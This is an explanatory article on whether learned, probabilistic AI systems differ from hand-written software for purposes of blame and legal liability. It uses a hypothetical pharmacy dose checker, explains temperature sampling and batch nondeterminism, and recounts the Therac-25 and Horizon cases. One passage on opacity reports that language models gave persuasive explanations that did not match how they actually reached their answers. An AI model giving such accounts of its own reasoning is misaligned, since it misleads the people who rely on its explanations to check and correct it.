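# Can probabilistic AI be treated as ordinary deterministic software when responsibility is assigned?

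## What does it mean to treat AI like ordinary software?

Ordinary software follows rules that people wrote. A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because a programmer typed in that rate. Developers build AI systems like those behind ChatGPT by fitting them to very large collections of data. Nobody writes out the rules these systems end up following, and they can give different answers to the same request. When either kind of program causes harm, somebody may have to pay compensation or take the blame. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the way a program acquired its behaviour should change who is responsible.

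*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that questions about accountability for AI are "not categorically different from questions courts have answered for centuries", and that the existing law of negligence and defective products provides the basic tools for answering them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues instead that opaque, adaptive systems, built by long chains of firms, undermine the core assumptions of liability law. Part of this disagreement comes from loose vocabulary.

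### Deterministic, probabilistic, learned

A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it has the same input and internal state. The internal state is everything the program has stored, so a banking app that shows a different balance on Tuesday than on Monday is still deterministic if a payment changed its records in between. A probabilistic system draws its output at random from a range of possible outputs, some more likely than others. A learned system gets its behaviour from a model fitted to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

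Whether a system is learned is a separate question from whether it is probabilistic or deterministic. A lottery program that draws its numbers from electronic noise is probabilistic, though a programmer wrote every line of it. A learned system that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" can be deterministic, always returning the same answer for the same image. Chatbots are usually both learned and probabilistic, which is probably why people use the two words interchangeably.

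Legal writing often merges the two contrasts. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, describes older rule-based AI as more predictable because people supply its rules and the same input produces the same output. Erica Stanford of the law firm CMS similarly writes in Global Legal Insights' *AI, Machine Learning & Big Data* (2025) that traditional software follows "deterministic fixed rules" and behaves as expected unless it has a traceable defect.

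In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes generative AI from ordinary software by how it is made. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a human programmed that feature, whereas generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". This difference doesn't depend on chance, since a language model with all its randomness switched off would still be grown. So when a company blames a failure on the "probabilistic" nature of AI, the real cause may be the model's learning rather than randomness.

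### One dose checker, built twice

Suppose a pharmacy chain buys a program that calculates doses. The pharmacist enters the medicine, the patient's weight and a measure of kidney function, and the program returns a daily dose. For one medicine, the right dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, halved for patients with weak kidneys. That rule is part of the program's specification, a statement of what the program must do for each kind of input, which someone can check it against. A patient who weighs 60 kilograms and has weak kidneys should get 150 milligrams. The program returns 300, the pharmacist dispenses it, and the patient ends up in hospital.

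Suppose the supplier built the program twice. One version is a table of rules, and a programmer left out the row that halves the dose for patients with weak kidneys. The other is a language model, which the supplier adapted with pharmacy texts and instructed to follow the dosing guide. In testing, the model halved the dose for these patients almost every time, but it failed to do so in this case.

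The injury and the breach of the specification are the same in both cases, but the failure rate, meaning the share of uses in which a system goes wrong in a defined way, is very different. The rule table will overdose every patient with weak kidneys who takes this medicine until somebody adds the missing row. If the language model fails for 1 such patient in 2,000, it is much safer as measured by the number of injuries.

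But a reviewer who reads the table can find the gap in an afternoon, and adding one row fixes it permanently. The language model has no such table, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers. Amodei concedes that developers do not know, at any precise level, why such a system makes the choices it does or why it occasionally errs. This difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output is called opacity.

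### Four meanings of "responsible"

If the patient asks who is responsible for the overdose, the answer depends on what the question means.

The question of responsibility may be about moral blame, the judgement that a person deserves criticism for what they did or failed to do. Blame usually requires that the person could have known better and could have acted otherwise. A programmer who skipped the final review of the table to get home early is easy to blame. The language model is a harder case, and some philosophers think it can leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be held responsible although no one meets the conditions.

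In law, negligence is liability for foreseeable harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as holding people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The rule applies whatever tool they use. Negligence also differs from blame because it is judged by what a reasonable person would have done. A pharmacist who honestly tried their best but fell short of that standard can be negligent without deserving much blame.

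Under strict liability, the patient could win without proving that anyone at the supplier was careless. The main form relevant here is product liability, which would require the patient to show that the product was defective, either because it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or because its design, manufacture or warning was unreasonably dangerous.

A party can also accept duties by contract. The supplier might promise the pharmacy chain that the checker will be right 99.9% of the time, and owe money whenever it falls short, however careful everyone was. Or it might promise nothing. Unlike the legal duties above, a contract usually binds only the parties to it, and the patient has probably never seen the supplier's contract with the chain.

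### Who might have to answer

Five parties could end up carrying some or all of the loss.

| Possible bearer | In the dose-checker case | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the general-purpose language model | Training data, training goals, general safeguards |
| Application developer | The supplier that built the dose checker | Instructions, adaptation, testing, warnings |
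| Deployer | The pharmacy chain | Whether to use the checker, for which patients, under what supervision |
| Professional user | The pharmacist | Whether to accept the dose on the screen |
| Affected person | The patient | Usually nothing |

The table includes the patient because the patient bears any loss that nobody else has to compensate. It omits the AI system because, as the Law Commission explains, the system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it.

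Building the checker on a language model adds at least one firm to the supply chain, and often more, because the rule-table version has no model developer. In the Law Commission's example of a medical diagnosis system, a healthcare provider hires a contractor to adapt another company's model. The contractor uses data that another firm helped prepare, and a software house may write the program around the model. It is currently unclear what each party owes the patient. The Commission fairly notes that long supply chains existed before AI and that the law has dealt with them before.

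*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how people customarily assign responsibility for simple tools such as cars and guns. They hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer when the machine departs from its specification. The paper casts doubt on applying this practice to autonomous AI, which may have no operator and no identifiable maker. The dose checker has both, so the practice gives a tentative answer. The pharmacist operated it, but it departed from its specification, which points to the supplier.

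Others would assign more responsibility to the user. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) says that generative AI is usually treated like a word processor or a spreadsheet, with whoever directs it responsible for the output. This affects professionals most. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its content whichever tool produced the draft. A pharmacist is in a similar position, although checking the output is less practical. The lawyer can look up every case in the filing, whereas a dose checker is useless to a pharmacist who has to recalculate every dose by hand. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* itself warns that opacity can create an illusion of user control.

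### Harder to predict, and so less responsible?

People in this debate often argue that learned systems are harder to predict than hand-written programs, and that this shifts responsibility to someone else or removes it. Evidence can settle the first claim, which is about engineering. The second is about what people owe each other, and it follows from the first only with a further premise, such as "nobody is responsible for an outcome they could not have predicted in detail".

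Martin Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, uses dice to argue against treating AI as deterministic software when assigning responsibility. A manufacturer of one-sided dice knows which face will land up, while a manufacturer of fair six-sided dice chooses only the distribution of rolls. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which fits one chosen number; for any number it is nearer 0.08%.) The manufacturer cannot predict when the streak will come, but knew it could happen and could have warned buyers or designed something else. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, weighted by the developer's choices about data and training. Hilbert writes that randomness "does not dissolve responsibility; it grades it", on the scale lawyers already use, from purpose down through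 knowledge and recklessness to negligence. A good warning can also shift some of the responsibility from the designer to the user.

The argument works against the crude version of the premise, because the supplier of the dose checker could have known that some patient would get a double dose, even though it could not have known which one. But the analogy overstates what the supplier knows. Anyone can calculate the odds of a die, whereas the supplier has to estimate its failure rate by testing, and a failure that occurs in 1 of every 2,000 relevant cases has about a 61% chance of never appearing in a test of 1,000 such cases. Hilbert also maintains that the chain of human decisions behind an AI output never breaks. This is plausible, but it shows only that there are people to question, not that any of them was careless or that a patient could prove it. Hilbert lists proof of fault inside an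 opaque model among the gaps that the law still has to fill.

The Law Commission is more cautious. Defendants might argue that an unpredicted output broke the chain of causation, or that no reasonable person would have foreseen it. If such arguments succeed, there may be nobody left to sue. The Commission treats these "liability gaps" only as a possibility. It also sees the opposite difficulty, that almost any harm from AI systems might count as foreseeable because everyone knows they do unexpected things.

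Unpredictability can even make an AI system's developer more likely to be held responsible. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by the barristers Lavy, Munden and colleagues. As Pinsent Masons describes the statement in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. The statement is expert opinion and does not bind a court, and very few AI liability cases have reached the English courts.

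California law makes this distinction. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system "autonomously caused the harm", but may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The supplier of the dose checker could therefore try to show that no reasonable firm would have anticipated this kind of error.

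### Two opposite things people mean by "ordinary software"

Treating AI as ordinary software may mean holding its maker responsible for everything the program does. The reasoning is that a human wrote the rules, so a human is behind each mistake, and the firm that sold the program should pay for it. European law has moved in this direction. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product in its own right and in certain cases presumes a defect or a causal link unless the maker shows otherwise.

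Treating AI like ordinary software may also mean licensing it on the same terms. Software companies have sold programs "as is" for decades, with no promise that they work and a low cap on liability. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, follow this pattern. OpenAI disclaims all warranties, puts any use of the output at the user's "sole risk", and caps its total liability at $100 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is greater. The terms cite "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" as the reason output may be wrong, and they forbid using output about a person to make medical decisions about that person. But the warranty disclaimer and the liability cap could apply equally well to spreadsheet software.

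A firm building a dose checker would come under different terms, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which make the customer "solely responsible" for all use of the outputs and for checking their accuracy. The supplier can write a similar clause into its own contract with the pharmacy chain, passing the risk on to the chain. Such clauses apply only as far as the law permits, as OpenAI's consumer terms state. They settle which firm bears a loss, but they do not by themselves remove any claim the law gives a patient who never agreed to them.

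Each approach treats the two dose checkers alike. If makers answer for their programs, the supplier pays for the overdose, whether it came from the rule table or the language model. If the licence governs and the law upholds it, the supplier pays little or nothing in either case. English law already distinguishes between programs by how they are supplied, not by how they work. Tom Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of the taskforce's statement, that strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 reaches AI only inside physical products, and that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". A patient whose overdose came from a dispensing machine with the checker built in could rely on the Act, but one whose pharmacist read the same dose off an app would probably have to prove that somebody was careless.

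## Where does the unpredictability of learned systems come from?

OpenAI's terms explain wrong output with the word "probabilistic", which covers at least six properties. The system picks its output at random, its arithmetic rounds differently from one run to the next, nobody specified its behaviour, nobody can easily explain that behaviour, the system changes after release, and it accepts almost any input. A developer can switch off the random picking with one setting. The last four properties are much harder to remove, and none of them requires randomness.

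### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a short piece of ordinary code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Suppose the pharmacy's dose checker is about to write the dose for the 60-kilogram patient with weak kidneys, and that each dose is a single token. The model gives the correct dose, 150 milligrams, a score of 2, while 300 milligrams gets 1 and 75 milligrams gets 0.

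The code divides each score by a setting called the temperature, raises e (about 2.718) to that power, and divides each result by their total so that the chances add up to 100%. At temperature 1, the three scores become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the correct dose has a chance of 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the exponential step, which widens the gaps between them.

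| Dose | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mg (correct) | 2 | 67% | 87% | 100% |
| 300 mg | 1 | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| 75 mg | 0 | 9% | 2% | 0% |

The scores can't be divided by a temperature of 0, so at that setting the code takes the token with the highest score. This makes the output less varied. In a University of New Mexico teaching page's example of naming a cat, low temperatures kept producing "Sir Whiskerflame von Purrington", while high ones produced "SpaghettiOs" and "Zorblax". The dose checker loses almost nothing at temperature 0, because a pharmacy doesn't want variety in its doses.

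The checker can still be wrong with the randomness turned off. If the top two scores were swapped, so that the model ranked 300 milligrams first, the checker would overdose this patient 67% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. Turning off the randomness removes occasional errors when the model's top-ranked answer is correct, but when that answer is wrong, the error occurs every time.

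A developer can also keep the randomness but make it repeatable. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by calculation from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) replayed 512 answers from each of three models at temperature 1, using the original seeds. Every answer was identical to the last bit, even though the servers were handling a different mix of other requests. A system that stores its seed is deterministic in the sense used here, because the seed is part of its internal state.

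### Rounding, and other people's requests

A commercial model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which has to do with how computers add numbers.

When a computer adds numbers, the total can depend on the order of addition, because the computer keeps only a limited number of significant digits. If it keeps three, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 102 different totals from shuffling and adding the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero.

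A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. The chip does many sums in parallel, but running a language model normally involves no step in which their finishing order matters. The article therefore shows that a common explanation among engineers is mostly wrong. They often blamed the unpredictability on the chip adding results in the order they finish, which varies by chance.

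To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up the sums differently depending on how many requests the batch contains. This changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the scores. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. A user who repeats a prompt at a busy moment may get a different answer because of other users' requests, which the user cannot see or control.

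The changes in the scores are usually tiny, so they affect which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. But once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the answers diverge.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected answers of 1,000 tokens each. There were 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to place Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Both are correct, so this particular flip did no harm.)

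The company then rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they add each request's numbers in the same order, no matter how many other requests are in the batch. It calls this batch-invariant computation. With the new code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slowed the server down. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one operation. According to the article, nobody had yet put much effort into speed.

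*LLM-42* (2026) objected that this slows the server for every user. In its test on a server handling 11 requests at once, a single request that needed a repeatable answer pushed the whole batch onto the slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. Later work has removed most of the slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that many of the fast routines already add in a fixed order, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. They held constant only the few values that control the switching. The time per token was then 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two common serving programs.

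### Is this effect inescapable?

In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), an article on AI and the law, Rane attributes non-determinism to the graphics chips used to train AI systems and concludes that such a system "cannot simply be built to be deterministic".

A learned system can be engineered to give the same output whenever it receives the same input. Thinking Machines Lab built such a system in 2025, and it points out that varying batches can change outputs on more than one kind of chip. Training is a separate matter, because a finished model's parameters don't change while people use it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic routines for both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from repeated runs, provided that the type of chip, the software versions, the number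 format and the division of work between chips stay the same.

Rane is closer to the truth about customers. If the dose checker's supplier rents a model from another firm, it cannot rewrite that firm's server code and must accept whatever variation the firm allows. The fix also has limits for firms that control their servers. *Vosti* (2026) explains that stable arithmetic is not enough if the scheduler or the memory cache feeds it different inputs. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), nobody seems to have evaluated an equivalent fix for models that generate images as of November 2026. Yuan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, offers a different remedy, storing a model's numbers in 16 bits but calculating in 32. This reduces rounding errors but requires more computation.

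A provider whose text model gives varying answers at temperature 0 has usually chosen speed or convenience over repeatability, though that may well be a sensible choice. The mistake does not defeat Rane's wider legal argument, which rests mainly on other ways that AI systems surprise people.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

If the supplier removes the variation caused by sampling and rounding, the dose checker will give the same answer to the same question every time. It can still be wrong in ways that nobody at the supplier expected.

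Rane says early AI researchers tried to write down all the knowledge a system would need as explicit rules. They failed because they kept meeting cases that the rules didn't cover. Learning from examples worked far better, but the pattern a model learns may not be the one its developer intended. In one of Rane's examples, an image classifier learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Such a classifier could label a dog in the snow as a wolf every time, without any randomness.

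The supplier can test the dose checker against the dosing rule, but that rule did not produce the model's behaviour in the way it would produce the rule table's. To restore that link, the supplier has to move the calculation from the model to the rule table. The model could read the pharmacist's note and pass the weight and the kidney result to the table, which would work out the dose. The model might still misread the note, but it could no longer omit the step of halving the dose.

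This works only for tasks that somebody can write down as rules. Nobody knows how to write a rule table for summarising a patient's history or answering questions about Richard Feynman. A general assistant has to handle tasks like these, so removing all its unspecified behaviour would leave it unable to do its job.

### Opacity

Training often starts from random values and adjusts them in many small steps. A model's developer can print out all of the billions of numbers that result, but this is of limited help because the numbers are not labelled and a single behaviour usually depends on a great many of them. Rane concludes that the only way to find out what a model has learned is to test it.

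A model's explanations of its own answers are unreliable. Rane cites research in which language models gave persuasive explanations that did not match how they had reached their answers. Developers can reduce opacity with tools that trace parts of a model's inner workings, but nobody can yet eliminate it in a large language model. A developer who needs a full explanation of every output has to use a much simpler model, which will perform much worse on most language tasks.

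Repeatability makes a failure easier to investigate because engineers can rerun it as often as they like and change one thing at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* gives debugging as one reason for building deterministic routines. But rerunning the dose checker and getting 300 milligrams again doesn't explain why the model failed to halve the dose.

### Change after release

The company that runs a model can replace it, retrain it or change the software around it, sometimes without the customer noticing. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at 18 published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could rerun only five and could not fully reproduce the results of any. This is weak evidence about updates, because random sampling and incomplete records could also prevent reproduction.

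A model's outputs can change even when the model itself does not. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* includes the type of chip and the version of the serving software among its conditions for reproducing outputs exactly, so a routine upgrade may change the outputs. Xin and colleagues tuned their own deterministic system separately for light and heavy traffic, and the wording of some answers differed between the two settings.

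A developer can prevent such changes by freezing everything, but this freezes the mistakes too. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) makes this point about models that run on phones without an internet connection. Nobody can patch such a model, so any flaw lasts as long as people keep using it. If the supplier of the dose checker promised never to change its model, the checker would keep making the same overdose errors.

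### Open-ended inputs

The rule-table version of the dose checker takes its inputs from a form. If the form allows 200 different weights and 100 levels of kidney function, there are 20,000 combinations for each medicine, and a computer can check all of them against the specification in moments. A text box, by contrast, allows 10^80 messages of 20 words, even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

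The earlier conversation is also part of the input. Johnson and Huo show this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Its answer to the same question about vaccines was good or bad depending on what the user had previously asked about the shape of the Earth. They used a low temperature, so random sampling contributed little to the difference. A tester who tried the vaccine question on its own could easily have missed the bad answer.

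A developer can remove this property by replacing the text box with a form. The pharmacist can then no longer mention anything the form has no field for, such as that a patient is about to start dialysis.

### Can errors follow from a formula?

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that chatbots' fabrication of court cases is partly deterministic, with a tipping point that can be calculated. Its main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The underlying formula comes from *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), by two of the same authors.

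The paper analyses a single attention head, the component of a language model that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. Large models contain many of these, arranged in layers. The paper sorts legal text into four types and gives each type a position on a plane:

- facts of the case at (0.4, −0.3)
- correct law at (0.8, 0)
- an unsettled legal question at (−0.2, −0.2)
- fabrication at (0.9, 0.5)

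The head's procedure involves no randomness. At each step, the head takes a weighted average of everything written so far and produces the type that best matches that average, as measured by the dot product (the product of the first coordinates plus the product of the second coordinates).

The lawyer's prompt consists of a fact, two unsettled questions and another fact. The toy model responds with two more facts, then six tokens of correct law, and then a fabrication. It switches to fabrication when the total for fabrication exceeds the total for correct law. While the model is writing correct law, each fact in the text adds about 0.151 to the total for correct law, and each unsettled question adds about 0.102. Each token of correct law adds about 0.152 to the total for fabrication. The four facts and two questions add up to 0.81. Five tokens of correct law bring the total for fabrication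 to only 0.76, but the sixth raises it to 0.91.

Correct law pushes the model towards fabrication because of where the four points were placed. Fabrication is further out than correct law and in a fairly similar direction, so a text consisting of correct law matches fabrication better (0.72) than it matches more correct law (0.64). If fabrication were at (0.7, 0.5) instead, this model would never fabricate anything.

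The paper also claims that the unsettled question is the main destabilising element, which would mean the tool fails just when a lawyer most needs help. The arithmetic suggests the opposite, because the questions add to the side of correct law. With a prompt of two facts and no questions, the same model starts fabricating after two tokens of correct law instead of six. Johnson and Huo even use the same four points to illustrate how added content can delay the tipping.

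The calculation shows that a process with no randomness can produce a run of good output and then bad output, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT invented the *Mata* cases this way. The authors call their model an intentional simplification and chose its numbers by hand.

Johnson and Huo, from the same research group, tested the idea on six small language models with 124 million to 410 million adjustable numbers each. They predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or after a delay, and report that 16 of 18 predictions were correct. Always guessing "immediately" would have got 13 right. Both wrong predictions involved negated sentences such as "The Earth is not flat". In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extended the test to seven models, the largest with 12 billion adjustable numbers, and classified 19 of 21 cases correctly. The models always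 chose the top-scoring token, so random sampling cannot explain the bad output.

This is reasonable evidence that some failures have a deterministic cause, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast them in a commercial chatbot. The 21 cases are three topics tried on seven models from three families, so they are not independent, and Huo and Johnson warn that the two outcomes were unevenly represented. The models are small and old by 2026 standards. Huo and Johnson also acknowledge that they could not examine the internal workings of ChatGPT-4o, the one commercial model they discuss in detail.

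Huo and Johnson conclude that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk". That may be true, but their conclusion hardly depends on the formula. After *Mata*, any lawyer could foresee that a chatbot might invent a case. Predicting which brief will contain an invented case, and in which sentence, would require a formula that works on the chatbot the lawyer is using.

### Repeatable is not the same as predictable

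A system can be repeatable, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, without being predictable, meaning that someone can tell in advance what it will do. For example, a dose checker running at temperature 0 on a batch-invariant server is repeatable, but its supplier may not know that it doubles the dose whenever the pharmacist types "renal impairment" instead of "weak kidneys". The supplier can reproduce the error after the first overdose, but repeatability would have helped beforehand only if someone had happened to test that wording.

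Random systems can be predictable in the aggregate, like Hilbert's dice, and language models sometimes are too. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using standard software and no random sampling. The load alone changed the wording of 790 answers from one model and 484 from the other, and changed the final answers to 33 and 16 problems, respectively. But the share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for the first model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the second. A customer could therefore have predicted quite accurately how many of the 1,319 problems a model would get right, but not whether it would get a particular borderline problem right when the server was busy.

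The dose checker's supplier can make such an estimate only if its test cases resemble what pharmacists type. The supplier can ensure this if pharmacists fill in a form, but it has to guess what they will type into a text box. A failure rate measured on tidy test notes may be a poor guide to how often the checker fails on a hurried pharmacist's abbreviations.

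## Was ordinary software ever fully predictable?

Even suppliers who write a program's rules by hand don't always know what it will do. In Global Legal Insights, Stanford describes traditional software as predictable apart from traceable defects, a description that fits a small rule table much better than a large program.

Even a form can accept more inputs than anyone can test. Suppose the rule-table version of the dose checker also asks for five other medicines the patient takes, chosen from a list of 1,000. The 20,000 combinations of weight and kidney function become about 1.7 × 10^17, and a computer checking a million every second would need more than 5,000 years. Programmers instead reason about the rules without trying every case, but this becomes harder as more rules affect one another.

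Programs from different firms can also affect one another. Stanford describes the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading programs, each following its own logic, reacted to one another and sent the market down nearly 1,000 points in minutes. Regulators could not fully work out who was responsible. Hand-written trading rules can produce such a feedback loop, although Stanford treats the crash as an example of autonomous AI.

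Timing errors are especially hard to find. Many programs run several processes at once, and the result can depend on which process reaches a step first, which programmers call a race condition. In the 1980s, race conditions in a medical machine called the Therac-25 killed people.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by a state-owned company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Eleven were in use in the US and Canada, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

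The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target, then passed the resulting X-rays through a filter that weakened them. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so a patient's safety depended on the turntable's position matching the beam. Older machines had physical interlocks that blocked the beam if something was out of place. AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

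In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which no manual at the hospital explained. The radiation had overloaded the machine's sensors, which indicated that the patient had received too low a dose. She pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless stops.

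The fault was in how three processes shared information. The first read the keyboard. The second looked up the beam settings for the mode she had typed and adjusted a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for corrections during that time, but a programming mistake made it stop checking after the first magnet. It then tested only whether the cursor had ever reached the bottom line, and treated the prescription as complete. Meanwhile, the third process read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

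Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), while the doctor had prescribed 180. The patient died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to reproduce the error, and had to practise typing quickly enough to trigger it. The fault was repeatable only when typing speed was treated as part of the input.

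A different fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. During setup, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter and checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86, and died of complications related to the overdose. The program's rule involved no randomness, but it was a matter of luck whether the operator pressed the button when the counter was at zero.

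An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same editing error as the machine in Tyler. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started typing on it. The Therac-20 still had its hardware interlocks, so nobody was hurt. Testing the code on the older machine would therefore have revealed little about how dangerous the code was on the new one.

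AECL had been very confident in its software. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors but put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch and said its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When the Yakima hospital reported an earlier suspected overdose, the company replied the machine could not have caused the injury.

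The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. After the last accident, it told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment, and it required new hardware safeguards. Leveson and Turner describe lawsuits over the first and last overdoses, both settled out of court. In one lawsuit, the lawyers tried to question the only programmer, but the parties settled first. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

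### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in thousands of branches. Horizon showed money missing where nobody had taken any. (If an accounting system records a £500 deposit twice, for example, the till looks £500 short.) The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, accused the sub-postmasters who ran the branches of theft, fraud and false accounting. The sub-postmasters had to dispute a set of accounts, whereas the Therac-25's victims had burns to show. The Law Gazette says that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, though other sources give this as the number prosecuted.

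A rule of evidence made these convictions easier to obtain. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, quotes the classic version of the rule, that without evidence to the contrary "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order". Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 was stricter about computers in England and Wales, allowing prosecutors to use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on this technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it when the repeal took effect in 2000.

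Defendants can rebut the presumption, but they need evidence that the computer went wrong, and the organisation that runs it usually holds that evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* lists other obstacles, including high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among everyone involved, including judges. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, calls the presumption naive. People assume that such impressive machines must be reliable, so they see little reason to spend a court's time on the question.

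Computer Weekly reports that the sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court and established in December 2019 that computer errors had caused the shortfalls, and that the government later decided to overturn hundreds of convictions. Some questions of responsibility are still open. Rose (2026), in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers*, reported in October that the board advising on compensation was worried that regulators might lack the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

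Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on changing it. Reform is difficult in practice because many prosecutions rely on phones and messages, and proving that every device worked could delay them badly. Limiting reform to AI systems would avoid most of that delay but exclude programs like Horizon, which ran on hand-written rules.

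Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords in March to abolish the presumption. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment would have required a court to be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or nobody could reasonably challenge it. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that "their criminal processes have not ground to a halt". He also said that the minister seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

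The presumption still appears to be in place in December 2026. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force since October, changed rules on witnesses, warrants and sentencing, but not those on expert and hearsay evidence. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed in June that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. The presumption is also part of the common law, so new rules might make it easier to challenge without abolishing it.

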